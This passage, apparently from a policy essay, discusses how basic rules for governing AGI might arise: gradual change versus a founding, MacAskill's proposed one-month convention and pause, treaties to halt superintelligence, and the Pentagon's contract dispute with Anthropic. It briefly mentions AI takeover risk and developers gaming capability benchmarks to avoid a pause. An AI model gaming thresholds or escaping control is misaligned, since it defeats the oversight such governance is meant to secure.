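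Both cases fit poorly with Mahoney and Thelen's expectation that a strong veto makes conversion difficult. The vetoes here are very strong, since any permanent member of the Security Council can block an amendment to the UN Charter and any member state can block an amendment to the European treaties. The explanation seems to be that a veto over the text does not always extend to how people apply it. European governments could block a new treaty but not a judgment, and once the Court had ruled, a single government that liked the result could stop the others from reversing it by amendment. The Security Council's permanent members benefited from the new practice because it let them show disapproval without blocking a decision.

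Mahoney and Thelen mention vetoes over both amending rules and reinterpreting them, but the distinction deserves more weight than they give it. A charter for AGI might require unanimous consent to amend and still be easy to convert to new purposes if one court, or one company's AI systems, had final authority to interpret it.

### The case for rules that grow

Some political thinkers hold that constitutions ought to develop gradually, without a founding. Edmund Burke argued for this in 1790 against the French revolutionaries, and the economist Friedrich Hayek developed the argument in the twentieth century.

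1. Much of the knowledge that a society needs to govern itself is scattered among its members, and some of it is know-how that nobody could write down.
2. A rule that has survived many disputes reflects what people learned from them, even if no one remembers the reasons.
3. People who draft a constitution can use only what they know at the time, so they leave most of this knowledge out.
4. People who change one rule at a time make mostly small mistakes, while people who replace all the rules together can make enormous ones.
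5. The effects of a small change are easier to see, and the change is easier to undo.
6. A society should therefore keep the rules it has inherited and alter them in small steps.

Neither Burke nor Hayek opposed all deliberate change. Burke thought a state that could not change could not preserve itself, and Hayek eventually drew up a model constitution.

There is some historical support for the claim that drafters cannot foresee what their rules will do. Mahoney and Thelen cite a study by Alan Jacobs of Social Security, the American public pension scheme. Roosevelt had workers pay for their pensions through contributions partly to stop populist politicians from expanding the scheme recklessly. Decades later, the contributions protected the scheme from conservatives who wanted to cut it. If Roosevelt could not foresee the effects of one financing rule, people drafting forty articles on governing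 AGI are unlikely to foresee the effects of theirs.

*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes treating some AI systems as a fourth power in society, alongside people, states and companies. It says that many of the most durable American checks on power grew incrementally, often without anyone intending them, but that a shared constitutional project held them together. It contrasts this with the incoherent patchwork of rules for AI. Judicial review fits this description. The Constitution does not expressly give courts the power to strike down statutes, and the Supreme Court asserted it in 1803, but it did so by interpreting a document that a founding had produced. The American record is therefore better evidence for gradual change after a founding than for doing without one, and Britain is a better example for Burke's side.

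The argument is weakest in claiming that rules survive because they contain wisdom, since many survive because they suit people powerful enough to keep them. Japan's district boundaries lasted so long partly because they helped the party that could have redrawn them. Small steps can also be hard to reverse. The political scientist Paul Pierson compared the effects of some gradual change to "termites in the basement", because the damage may appear suddenly, long after it began.

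### When circumstances change faster than rules

This argument may hold in ordinary times but not during an intelligence explosion, because trial and error takes time. Suppose it takes ten years for a bad rule to cause trouble, for people to trace the trouble to the rule, and for a court or legislature to correct it. A century then allows ten corrections in a row. If AI compresses a century of technological change into a decade, as MacAskill and Moorhouse expect, there is time for only one correction during all that change.

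Governance can drift even if the rules stay the same. The political scientists Daniel Galvin and Jacob Hacker describe how a policy's outcomes can shift, sometimes dramatically, when nobody updates it to fit new circumstances. This effect can be larger when circumstances change faster.

Under a rule that the police obey the interior minister, officers can still refuse an order. Their ability to refuse is the kind of unwritten safeguard that Burke argued reformers should respect. If obedient machines replace the officers, that safeguard disappears even though the rule's wording stays the same. A legislature that left the rule alone out of caution would have permitted a more radical change than most constitutional amendments make.

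This reply shows that inaction is not always the cautious choice, but not that an assembly would do better, since delegates would also be writing rules for conditions they had barely had time to observe. Gradual change could also speed up, for example if a legislature made every rule about AI expire after a year and officials used AI systems to detect harmful effects sooner. But some effects take years to appear however closely anyone watches, so a legislature that revised its rules every year would often make a new correction before it had seen the results of the last one.

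## The case for a founding and a proposal to hold one

Trial and error may be too slow to govern an intelligence explosion, which gives people a reason to write new basic rules deliberately. An argument that they will do so has five premises.

1. Advanced AI raises questions about power that existing rules do not answer.
2. The questions arrive together, and faster than ordinary politics can handle them.
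3. Political leaders realise this while they can still act.
4. Leaders expect to do better from a bargain than from a contest for control.
5. They can make the bargain binding.

If all five premises are true, leaders will probably negotiate an explicit settlement, which would be a founding. The first two premises establish only that societies need new rules. Societies can go a very long time without rules they need. Britain's Parliament announced in 1911 that it intended to replace the House of Lords, and it still has not done so. A founding becomes likely only if the people in power also notice the need, prefer an agreement to a fight, and expect the agreement to hold.

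### The need for new rules

Some gaps in existing rules are easy to find. Nobody wrote the law of the sea with fusion power in mind, though fusion could make the deuterium in seawater very valuable. Laws on policing assume that police officers are people. Few laws set out what anyone would owe AI systems that turned out to be conscious.

But a gap in the rules rarely stops anyone from acting. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries from claiming the Moon or any other celestial body, but does not settle whether a company may keep what it mines there. In 2015 the US Congress let American companies keep it by passing a statute, without an assembly or a new treaty. Where legislators do nothing, a default applies, so an AI system that no law mentions is somebody's property. Unanswered questions can therefore lead to drift as easily as to a founding.

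The case that the questions will arrive together comes mainly from MacAskill and Moorhouse. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, they use "grand challenges" to mean developments that force people to make important, hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession. Examples include new weapons of mass destruction, races for resources in space, and digital beings that deserve moral consideration. The rapid progress they forecast does not depend on AI improving its own software. In their summary of the paper, they still expect rapid progress if computing power soon stops growing and efficiency gains slow, provided that AI can do much of the work of human researchers.

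Even if many inventions arrive together, a parliament could consider them separately, sending police robots to one committee and asteroid mining to another, as it does with other subjects. MacAskill replies that the questions will reach the political agenda at about the same time, that somebody must deal with problems nobody has thought of yet, and that the answers will affect one another. For example, the effects of a law that let AI systems vote would depend heavily on whether companies could make a million copies of one in an afternoon.

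Speed also makes an assembly harder to hold. The delegates at San Francisco needed two months to finish the UN Charter, even with an American draft to work from.

### What leaders have noticed

By late 2026 some leaders had noticed at least part of the problem. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that people might soon play little or no part in developing AI, and called this a tipping point. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he promised to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek an agreement called the Manchester Compact. Legislators had acted earlier. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) described bills in the United States and Britain to ban superintelligence.

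Burnham's warning drew on a letter from the government's AI Security Institute. He read from it in an exchange that Byrne (2026) published as *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. The institute told him that companies now use AI to build their next models and that this seems to be speeding up development, though how far it will go is highly uncertain. As one measure of the change, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI valued its research agents' usage in September at about twice what it paid its human researchers, excluding shares.

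Burnham mainly noticed a problem of safety. He wants AI to do what people intend, developers to disclose risks, independent experts to check their work, and the public to have good reason to trust the technology. His core principle is that humans must always keep control of AI systems, but it doesn't specify which humans. A dictator with perfectly obedient police robots would satisfy the principle, though not Burnham's separate wish that elected governments should shape AI's future. A government could agree to everything on his list without deciding who commands the machines or who owns what they produce.

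History gives some reason to expect leaders to act too late. *The Contradictions of James Madison and, Therefore, of American Constitutionalism*, an essay in the California Law Review, observes that major constitutional reform elsewhere has too often followed defeat in a catastrophic war, as in Germany and Japan. Both countries still got new constitutions, and General MacArthur's staff drafted Japan's in about a week in February 1946. A founding can therefore happen even if leaders don't foresee what is coming and never bargain as equals, because a victor can dictate the terms. The five premises describe a negotiated founding, which is only one way to get a charter.

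### Bargaining against a rival

Suppose that two states are competing for control of the world after AGI. One has a 70% chance of winning everything, and a contest would destroy a tenth of the prize. On average, the stronger state would end up with 63% of the original prize and the weaker with 27%. Both would do better under any agreement that gave the stronger state between 63% and 73%. Many leaders would also accept a smaller share to avoid the risk of losing everything, which leaves more room for a deal.

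The deal can fail if the two states disagree about their chances. If the stronger state thinks its chance of winning is 90% and the weaker thinks its own is 40%, the stronger will demand at least 81% of the prize and the weaker at least 36%, which add up to more than the whole. Such disagreements are likely in an intelligence explosion, because nobody has lived through one and each government knows things about its own AI systems that the other does not.

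Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* reports that President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that he would resist attempts to rein in "super intelligence". A few hours later, Burnham offered Britain as an honest broker. One speech doesn't show what Trump would accept in a negotiation, but he did not sound like he wanted a deal, and a broker needs parties who do. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) makes the same point about the British plan, which needs both the United States and China.

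Even if leaders wanted a bargain, they might not trust each other to keep it. Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, argues that any treaty on superintelligence is open to defection because the first state or company to build a well-behaved superintelligence could gain so much. He proposes a public agreement to punish defectors by more than they gain. He also hopes that a future superintelligence would learn from this agreement how people wanted it to remedy the defection that created it. Neither part is dependable, because the other states might be too weak to punish a successful defector, and the defector would probably have trained its superintelligence to serve the defector.

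These doubts compound. Someone who gives each of the last three premises a 60% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should put the chance of a negotiated founding at only about 22%.

### The board Sam Altman did not create

In 2016 Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI, read James Madison's notes on the Philadelphia convention of 1787 because he was thinking about how to bring AI into the world democratically. He told The New Yorker that OpenAI intended to let people across much of the world elect a new board to govern AI. He said that if he weren't involved, he would be asking why these people got to decide what happened to him. The historian Jill Lepore points out in *How We the People Lost Control of Our Lives*, an essay for The New York Times, that nobody created the board. In 2017 Altman toured the United States while he considered running for governor of California, and published a manifesto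 calling for a new social contract.

Altman saw the need for a founding early and had studied the best-known example, but he did not hold one. His case is weaker evidence about governments, because OpenAI was then a small research laboratory that could not organise a world election and had no rival offering anything in return for sharing control.

Altman has continued to propose rules since 2016. The New Atlantis' *Sam Altman Doesn't Want To Be Your AI King* quotes his later suggestion that governments and trusted international institutions write a governing document for AI developers to follow. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they want AI companies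 to agree on the limits and to have safeguards in place before each increase. Governments or companies make the rules in these later proposals, whereas in 2016 voters were going to choose the people who made them.

Lepore wants Americans to revive the constitutional convention as a way to deal with AI. Americans used to be very good at holding conventions. Between 1776 and 1787 the thirteen states adopted at least 20 constitutions, and about 30,000 men served as delegates. Massachusetts voters rejected a constitution in 1778 mainly because the legislature had written it, and a convention then wrote the one the state still uses. The states have held nearly 250 conventions since 1776, but none has held a full one since 1986. Many of the Philadelphia delegates had already helped write constitutions, but hardly any American politician now in office has. This inexperience makes a founding less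 likely, and perhaps worse if it happens.

### MacAskill's one-month convention

William MacAskill's *A global convention to govern the intelligence explosion* proposes a way to get leaders to hold a convention at the right time. Forethought's *Articles by William MacAskill* lists it under 26 January 2026. He published it as work in progress, from a line of research he did not plan to pursue.

The plan begins with a threshold that marks the start of the intelligence explosion. A panel of leading experts decides whether AI has crossed it, guided by technical benchmarks, AI investment figures and macroeconomic statistics. MacAskill wants the threshold to come before AI systems pose a serious risk of taking over, and before one country is so far ahead that others can no longer threaten it. Other countries might threaten to steal its AI models, refuse to sell it essential equipment, or even retaliate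 with nuclear weapons. The threshold must also come late enough for politicians to see that an intelligence explosion is close, and for capable AI systems to help delegates deliberate.

The United States would commit in advance to pause work on the most capable AI models for one month once the panel declares that AI has crossed the threshold, and would hold the convention during that month. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too and refrained from aggressive acts such as stealing models. MacAskill has mainly China and some European countries in mind. He compares these conditions to the creation of the UN, when countries earned membership partly by joining the war against the Axis. The delegates could offer input, but he expects the United States to make the final decisions, since he thinks a more equal arrangement is much less feasible politically.

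The delegates draft a series of treaties covering an enormous agenda. Some deal with AI, including limits on its further development, spending on safety, and how many people may have superintelligence. Others divide up resources that new technology makes valuable, such as solar power in space, or regulate new weapons and very advanced tools of persuasion and surveillance. The delegates also have to decide how to protect democracy and people's economic power once machines can replace human workers, soldiers and police. They settle what rights, if any, digital beings have and which kinds of AI system people may create. Several treaties drafted in one month for this declared purpose would amount to a founding once governments adopted them, even if no single charter combined them.

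The plan's central idea is to set a clear starting point for a gradual process. People grow up gradually, but most countries choose one birthday as the start of adulthood, so everyone knows who may vote. An intelligence explosion might advance a little every week, without any week that clearly calls for action. A panel's declaration that it had begun would give politicians an occasion to act and campaigners something to rally around. Researchers could prepare for the convention years ahead. MacAskill notes that people often do most of the work on a new country's constitution long before a convention meets.

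He also thinks a pause is most valuable at this point, because events are about to speed up and people can see more clearly what is coming. If a month proved too short, the delegates could extend it or postpone particular irreversible steps, such as claiming resources in space.

A birthday works as a threshold because nobody disputes the date, but people could dispute the panel's decision. It would halt work at some of the world's most valuable companies, which would have strong reasons to contest it or to keep their results just below the benchmarks. The evidence might also be inconclusive. If such a panel had met in November 2026, experts could have defended either answer. The panel would have had the AI Security Institute's letter, which described AI already speeding up AI development, but the institute could not predict how far this would go.

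### Objections to the convention

The United States might have no reason to pause if it could gain far more power by racing ahead. MacAskill replies that a convention would make other countries less likely to steal the technology, cut off supplies or attack pre-emptively. He also thinks political leaders would be nervous about an intelligence explosion because they already hold power and might lose it. If they still refused to pause, AI researchers could form a union whose members would stop work after the threshold unless the government kept its promise. But the strike would be weakest when it was needed, because AI systems would by then be doing much of the research.

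The pause itself would set the United States back fairly little. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimated that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might take about six months to catch up. A one-month pause would use up about a sixth of that lead, and less if China paused too. MacAskill accepts that the plan might fail if the lead were only a few months. The United States would lose more from the treaties if they required it to share power it could otherwise keep. A president might willingly host the convention and then refuse to sign any significant treaty.

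Suppose the United States signed the treaties, but a year later was so far ahead that nobody could make it comply. MacAskill replies that it might keep its word anyway, or that the treaties might include guarantees, such as a rule that an international collaboration must carry out all further AI development. The first reply relies on goodwill. The second is much stronger because such a rule would prevent the dominance that makes the treaties unenforceable, but it would require the leading country to give up its lead.

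MacAskill concedes that the League of Nations and the UN have had little power to enforce their decisions. He points to narrower agreements that worked better, such as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the agreement that created the World Trade Organization. The first three each deal with a single problem. The trade agreement is the closest to his convention because it combined many subjects, but governments took more than seven years to negotiate it. His one-month schedule is plausible only if governments have settled most of the text beforehand. It also leaves out ratification, which took the US Senate another month for the UN Charter.

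The plan works best if the intelligence explosion takes several months or a few years. If it took days, it might be far advanced before delegates arrived. MacAskill thinks such a fast explosion is very unlikely and suggests governments could agree in advance to start the pause as soon as AI crossed the threshold. If progress were slow, ordinary politics could deal with the issues, and he sees no significant harm in holding a convention anyway.

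One commenter thought the proposal could do harm, because everyone might wait for an intelligence explosion that never came and neglect the dangers that built up from gradual progress. The panel might also declare an explosion too early because AI had met some benchmark. Britain shows how waiting for an agreement can delay other rules. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), the government will seek common safeguards through the G20 before it introduces a dedicated AI law, although members of Parliament want stronger oversight at home. It still plans to pass a cyber security bill without waiting for an agreement.

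MacAskill considers immediate regulation the most compelling major alternative to his plan. He thinks the prospect of a convention would encourage more regulation beforehand, because people would start preparing for it. That may be true of think tanks, but a minister who wants to avoid a difficult decision could use a future convention as an excuse. The same commenter noted that disbelief could help, because governments that never expect AI to reach the threshold might promise more than they otherwise would.

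### Treaties with other triggers

Other groups have drafted treaties to limit AI development itself. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a global moratorium on dangerous AI development, with provisions borrowed from nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. The campaign group PauseAI argues that no country will pause alone for long, and wants national leaders to agree on a treaty at a summit.

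Two proposals from 2025 disagree about when governments should halt AI development. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) recommends a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, in which governments would commit now to a later halt. The treaty develops an idea that the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, first published in TIME in 2024. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute instead want governments to halt as soon as they can agree to.

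| | Conditional treaty (Scholefield and colleagues) | Halt on superintelligence (Scher and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Who drafts it | Governments, with at least the United States and China among the signatories | Governments led by the United States and China, which could start from a sample text the researchers have written |
| What triggers it | AI safety institutes judge that the risks have become unacceptable | Nothing beyond the agreement itself, which applies before anyone trains a dangerous system |
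| What makes it bind | Each signatory's interest in checking that the others comply | Chip tracking, inspections, export controls and sanctions, with stronger measures to disrupt a project if these fail |

Existential Risk Observatory's *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* builds on a suggestion by the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others that developers make commitments which take effect when AI systems show particular dangerous abilities. Governments might accept a conditional promise more readily because it requires little of them today. But Scher and colleagues reply that nobody can reliably predict when dangerous abilities will appear. Once someone has trained a dangerous system, governments must control everyone who runs it, not only those who train new ones. Delay also gives more countries time to acquire AI chips or build secret facilities. Miotti (2026),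 in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urges governments to act now rather than wait for another warning shot.

This is also an objection to MacAskill's threshold. He answers that more people will support action when an intelligence explosion is visibly close. Both sides have a point, because support for a treaty may grow as the treaty becomes harder to enforce. Too few governments might sign an early treaty, but if they wait, they may no longer be able to check compliance.

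Scher and colleagues' draft would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². Several models released by 2025 had already exceeded the higher limit. Anyone with more computing hardware than the equivalent of sixteen H100 processors, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their hardware in a monitored facility.

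A fixed limit like this is vulnerable to drift in the narrow sense. Past trends suggest that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After three years at that rate, a developer who stayed within the limit could train a model that would have required 27 times as much computation when governments signed the agreement. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict some research on better training methods and to let governments change the limits later.

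Their agreement would postpone most of the questions on MacAskill's agenda, since it aims to stop AI progress before AGI can automate AI research. But it would settle one important question about power, because an Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first members, would govern the agreement and could admit other states. Countries that stayed outside would lose access to advanced AI chips. The United States and China would have a privileged position similar to that of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. Scher and colleagues admit that the controls could help authoritarian governments, but they think the present course is worse because it might leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence.

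They also acknowledge that governments do not yet have the will to sign. They propose reaching the full agreement in stages, beginning with measures that make AI projects more transparent and build confidence between countries. They argue that arms control developed in a similar way. Governments agreed on the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1956, the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, and the United States and the Soviet Union signed the START treaty in 1991 after nine years of intermittent talks. Like the European treaties, each was an explicit agreement with a date, but none alone founded the system of nuclear controls.

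## Rules made by contract, default and voluntary accord

While governments consider treaties like these, officials and companies are already writing rules for AI into purchase contracts. Companies also set rules through their services' default settings and terms of use, and other rules are public promises that nobody is legally required to keep. Some of these rules settle who may decide what an AI system does, though none is a founding moment.

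### The Pentagon's contract with Anthropic

In July 2025 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms let military customers use it for foreign intelligence analysis and cyberattacks, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls these limits purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them and could not see what the department asked Claude to do.

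That autumn the department asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. The two sides were therefore negotiating by private email over how a contract should handle a gap in the law that a legislature might have filled.

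On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, extended the demand to every Pentagon contract for AI, ordering that each include "any lawful use" language within 180 days. On 24 February he met Amodei and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If it refused, he would either designate the company a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or invoke a law that could compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats treated Anthropic as both essential and a danger to national security.

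Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and accused the company of trying to make the department "obey their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution". Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation about an hour later and formalized it on 3 March.

Within hours of Hegseth's announcement, OpenAI had its own deal with the Pentagon. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) recounts that the two sides had negotiated it in a few days and that Sam Altman later admitted it was rushed. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic, and some users boycotted OpenAI. By 2 March, Altman had posted amendments on X that ruled out intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. OpenAI also said that Pentagon intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency,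 would need a separate agreement to use its services.

### Who interprets the terms

Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, calls this way of governing AI "regulation by contract". Unlike a statute, which legislators debate in public and which applies generally, a contract applies only to the parties who signed it, and the public may never see the whole text. OpenAI did not disclose what type of legal agreement it had made with the Pentagon, although the type determines what OpenAI can do if the Pentagon breaks the terms.

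Anthropic's and OpenAI's limits sounded alike, but Tillipman thinks the main difference was who had the authority to interpret them. Anthropic reportedly wanted explicit prohibitions that it could enforce itself. OpenAI's terms define its limits by referring to existing laws and Pentagon policies, which the government interprets.

Suppose the Pentagon's lawyers conclude that it may buy the location records of a million Americans from data brokers and have an AI system search them. The supplier could object if its contract explicitly bans mass surveillance, but if the contract forbids only what the law forbids, the lawyers' conclusion may settle the matter, at least until a court considers it. The word "intentionally" gives the department a further argument, since it could describe the search as a hunt for foreign agents that happened to turn up information about Americans. Tillipman warns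 that this qualifier might nullify the whole prohibition unless the contract defines domestic surveillance.

OpenAI says its contract refers to the relevant laws and policies "as they exist today". This wording is an attempt to stop the limits from loosening when officials rewrite a policy. Even if it works, it offers less protection against a new interpretation of an old policy.

A supplier that disagrees with the government's interpretation has few ways to stop the government from acting on it. Under ordinary federal contracts, the supplier usually has to keep working during a dispute and claim money afterwards. Anthropic's 2025 agreement was an "other transaction", a more flexible type of agreement in which the only dispute procedures are those the parties negotiate. Ending the agreement cannot undo past uses, and the supplier may be unable to end it in practice. The Washington Post reported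 that commanders had come to depend on Claude so heavily that the administration would use government powers to keep it if Anthropic tried to withdraw it before a replacement was ready.

Technical control may matter more than a contract's wording. OpenAI says the Pentagon can use its models only through the cloud, where OpenAI can monitor use and update the software that checks for forbidden requests. Anthropic wanted stronger promises but had no comparable control over Claude once the Pentagon had installed it, so OpenAI may have had more control in practice despite accepting weaker promises. That control is insecure, because Hegseth's memo also told the Pentagon to prefer models without usage constraints that might limit lawful operations. Altman told his staff that they don't get to make operational decisions. He hoped the government would put up with OpenAI's safeguards because its models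 were the best, and he expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to offer to do whatever the Pentagon wanted.

### Two courts and two statutes

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two statutes, and Congress had assigned challenges under one of them to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim on 27 August. The statute at issue concerns the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. The government had dropped its argument that Anthropic could access Claude after delivery, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque. Lin found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising them, and had given it no chance to respond. She also noted that Emil Michael,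 the under secretary whose memorandum described Anthropic as hostile, emailed Amodei the day after the formal designation to say that they were "very close" on a contract. Lin stressed that the department could choose any AI supplier, but it could not forbid its contractors to do unrelated business with Anthropic.

The D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 against Anthropic on 25 September. The statute at issue, passed in 2018, covers the risk that "any person" will "manipulate" a product to deny its function. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority accepted that Anthropic had noble intentions but held them irrelevant. Anthropic could not alter a model it had already delivered, but it shaped Claude's behaviour whenever it trained a new version, and the department could not use old versions forever.

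These two results can both stand because the statutes use different words. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the statute in her case. But the courts disagree about why the government acted. Lin thought it was retaliating for speech, whereas the D.C. Circuit thought it excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, attributes the contrast partly to how far each court deferred to the department on national security.

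On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

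### How a contract clause could harden

Contract terms are easy to change. OpenAI and the Pentagon, for example, amended theirs over a weekend. A clause becomes harder to change when officials put it in every contract, as Hegseth did by memo for the Pentagon's AI purchases. The General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, has since drafted a similar clause that would forbid AI systems from refusing government requests because of the supplier's own policies.

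The D.C. Circuit's ruling makes the clause harder to resist. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. If every supplier accepts the clause for ten years, officials may come to think it improper for any company to limit how the government uses AI. This would be a customary rule, like those that govern British ministers, on a constitutional subject. Only the executive branch would have chosen it, and citizens would live under it without being party to any of the contracts.

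The clause does not create new surveillance powers, and Congress could still restrict existing ones. But its effect could grow without a change in wording. In 2026 "any lawful use" mostly covers software that helps analysts and commanders. If AI systems later do the work of soldiers and police, the same clause will prevent suppliers from refusing any use of those systems that the government considers lawful.

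A rule that favours suppliers could also become entrenched. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told the department at a December 2025 meeting that it would have to call them in real time to request an exception to one of their limits. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic wanted a role in military decisions beyond its usage policy. Still, an army that had to phone its supplier during an operation would be uncomfortably close to the position of the invented interior ministry. Hegseth's objection to a private veto is reasonable even if his response was unlawful. Tillipman wants Congress and the courts to settle these questions, rather than leaving them to the Pentagon or a company alone.

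### Default settings as a constitution

Most users of AI never negotiate a contract but accept the company's terms and the service's default settings. The political scientist Allison Stanger argues that the design of these services works as a constitution because it determines who may use a system, on what terms, and who can change those terms. In her account, power is centralised in one company that trains the model, owns the computers it runs on, and can revise the rules by itself. The documents in which companies set out how their models should behave are also defaults of this kind.

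Her other main complaint is that people cannot leave without losing something valuable. Someone who uses an AI system for months builds up a history of conversations and corrections that makes it more useful to them, and they can't take this to a competitor. Stanger thinks portability would turn her other principles into rights, because people have some power over the company if they can leave and are otherwise its subjects.

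Companies can also decide who gets access to their models. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its most capable model from the public and offered it to about fifty vetted partners. Stanger says this may have been responsible, but objects that one private company made such an important decision alone. She doubts that companies can bind themselves. Facebook created an Oversight Board in 2020 to rule on its content decisions and eventually gave it more than $200 million. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg ended fact-checking and rewrote the platform's rules on speech without consulting or warning the board.

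As that example shows, the company can easily change defaults that users find hard to change, so the defaults are a constitution only in the minimal sense that an absolute monarchy has one. A default becomes entrenched when the company also finds it hard to change, for example because hospitals, schools and government offices have arranged their work around it, or because courts treat it as the normal standard of care.

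Stanger would replace these arrangements with a federation of small AI systems, each run by a local institution such as a public library. A system's charter might last three years and lapse unless the community's board voted to renew it. This reverses the usual effect of a default, which is to keep an arrangement in place when nobody acts. At the invented interior ministry, such a clause would have switched off the setting that let the supplier review police orders if nobody had looked at it. Stanger estimates that starting with 100 to 150 institutions would cost $1 billion to $1.5 billion over three years. Her alternative to rule by default is itself a modest founding, which she wants civil society to undertake deliberately.

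### Switching supplier or changing the law

One objection is that a company is not a government, because its customers can go elsewhere. The events of March 2026 support this. After the OpenAI deal, the boycott helped make Claude the most popular app in Apple's App Store, and OpenAI changed its terms within days. Stanger's claim that people cannot take their accumulated history with them is also too strong. Several services let users download their past conversations, and European data protection law gives people moving to another service a right to take the personal data they have provided. It's harder, though, to move what a system has inferred about someone, or the habits and software that an office has built around the system.

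Even the Pentagon, one of the most powerful customers in the world, with other suppliers eager to replace Anthropic, gave its staff 180 days to remove Claude. A small hospital would have less money and fewer engineers for such a change. Switching also helps only if a competitor offers different rules. If every company reserves the right to revise its terms whenever it likes, a customer who objects to that can't avoid it by switching.

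Competition among AI suppliers may protect the armed forces while exposing the people they might watch. If xAI would do whatever the Pentagon wanted, as Altman predicted, no supplier could hold a veto over the armed forces. But those who might be watched are not customers in that market, so they cannot protect themselves by switching suppliers.

Running AI on a computer you own would weaken the supplier's position. Stanger mentions a chip that lets a laptop run a model approaching the abilities of the best ones, but notes that an AI agent may still follow permissions that its maker can change remotely. That objection is a good one for many commercial agents, but much weaker for a model whose files the owner holds and can modify.

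Legislatures can override defaults, sometimes quickly. Stanger compares portable AI histories to portable phone numbers. Americans can keep their numbers because Congress passed a law in 1996 requiring phone companies to allow it. She also describes how Taiwan dealt in 2024 with a wave of investment scams that used faked videos. Its digital ministry recruited 447 citizens by text-message lottery to discuss what platforms should do. Within months, legislators had made platforms responsible for fraudulent advertisements and required disclosure of faked videos.

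For now, the defaults of AI companies are rules that the law can still overrule. Stanger's word "constitution" better describes what they could become than what they are. Whether they become one depends on how many institutions lose the ability to do without them before a legislature takes an interest.

### Promises that nobody has to keep

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed an accord on AI, which his administration calls "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. The vice president presented the accord as an alternative to regulation, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

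The accord had no dates at first, but the companies agreed on some in early December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have an independent committee of its board review compliance. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish, so a company could meet every date on the list before its auditor has reported anything.

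France's Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November, has a wider membership but is vaguer. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* reports that signatories promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and share alerts about serious incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but Google, Meta, the United States and China did not.

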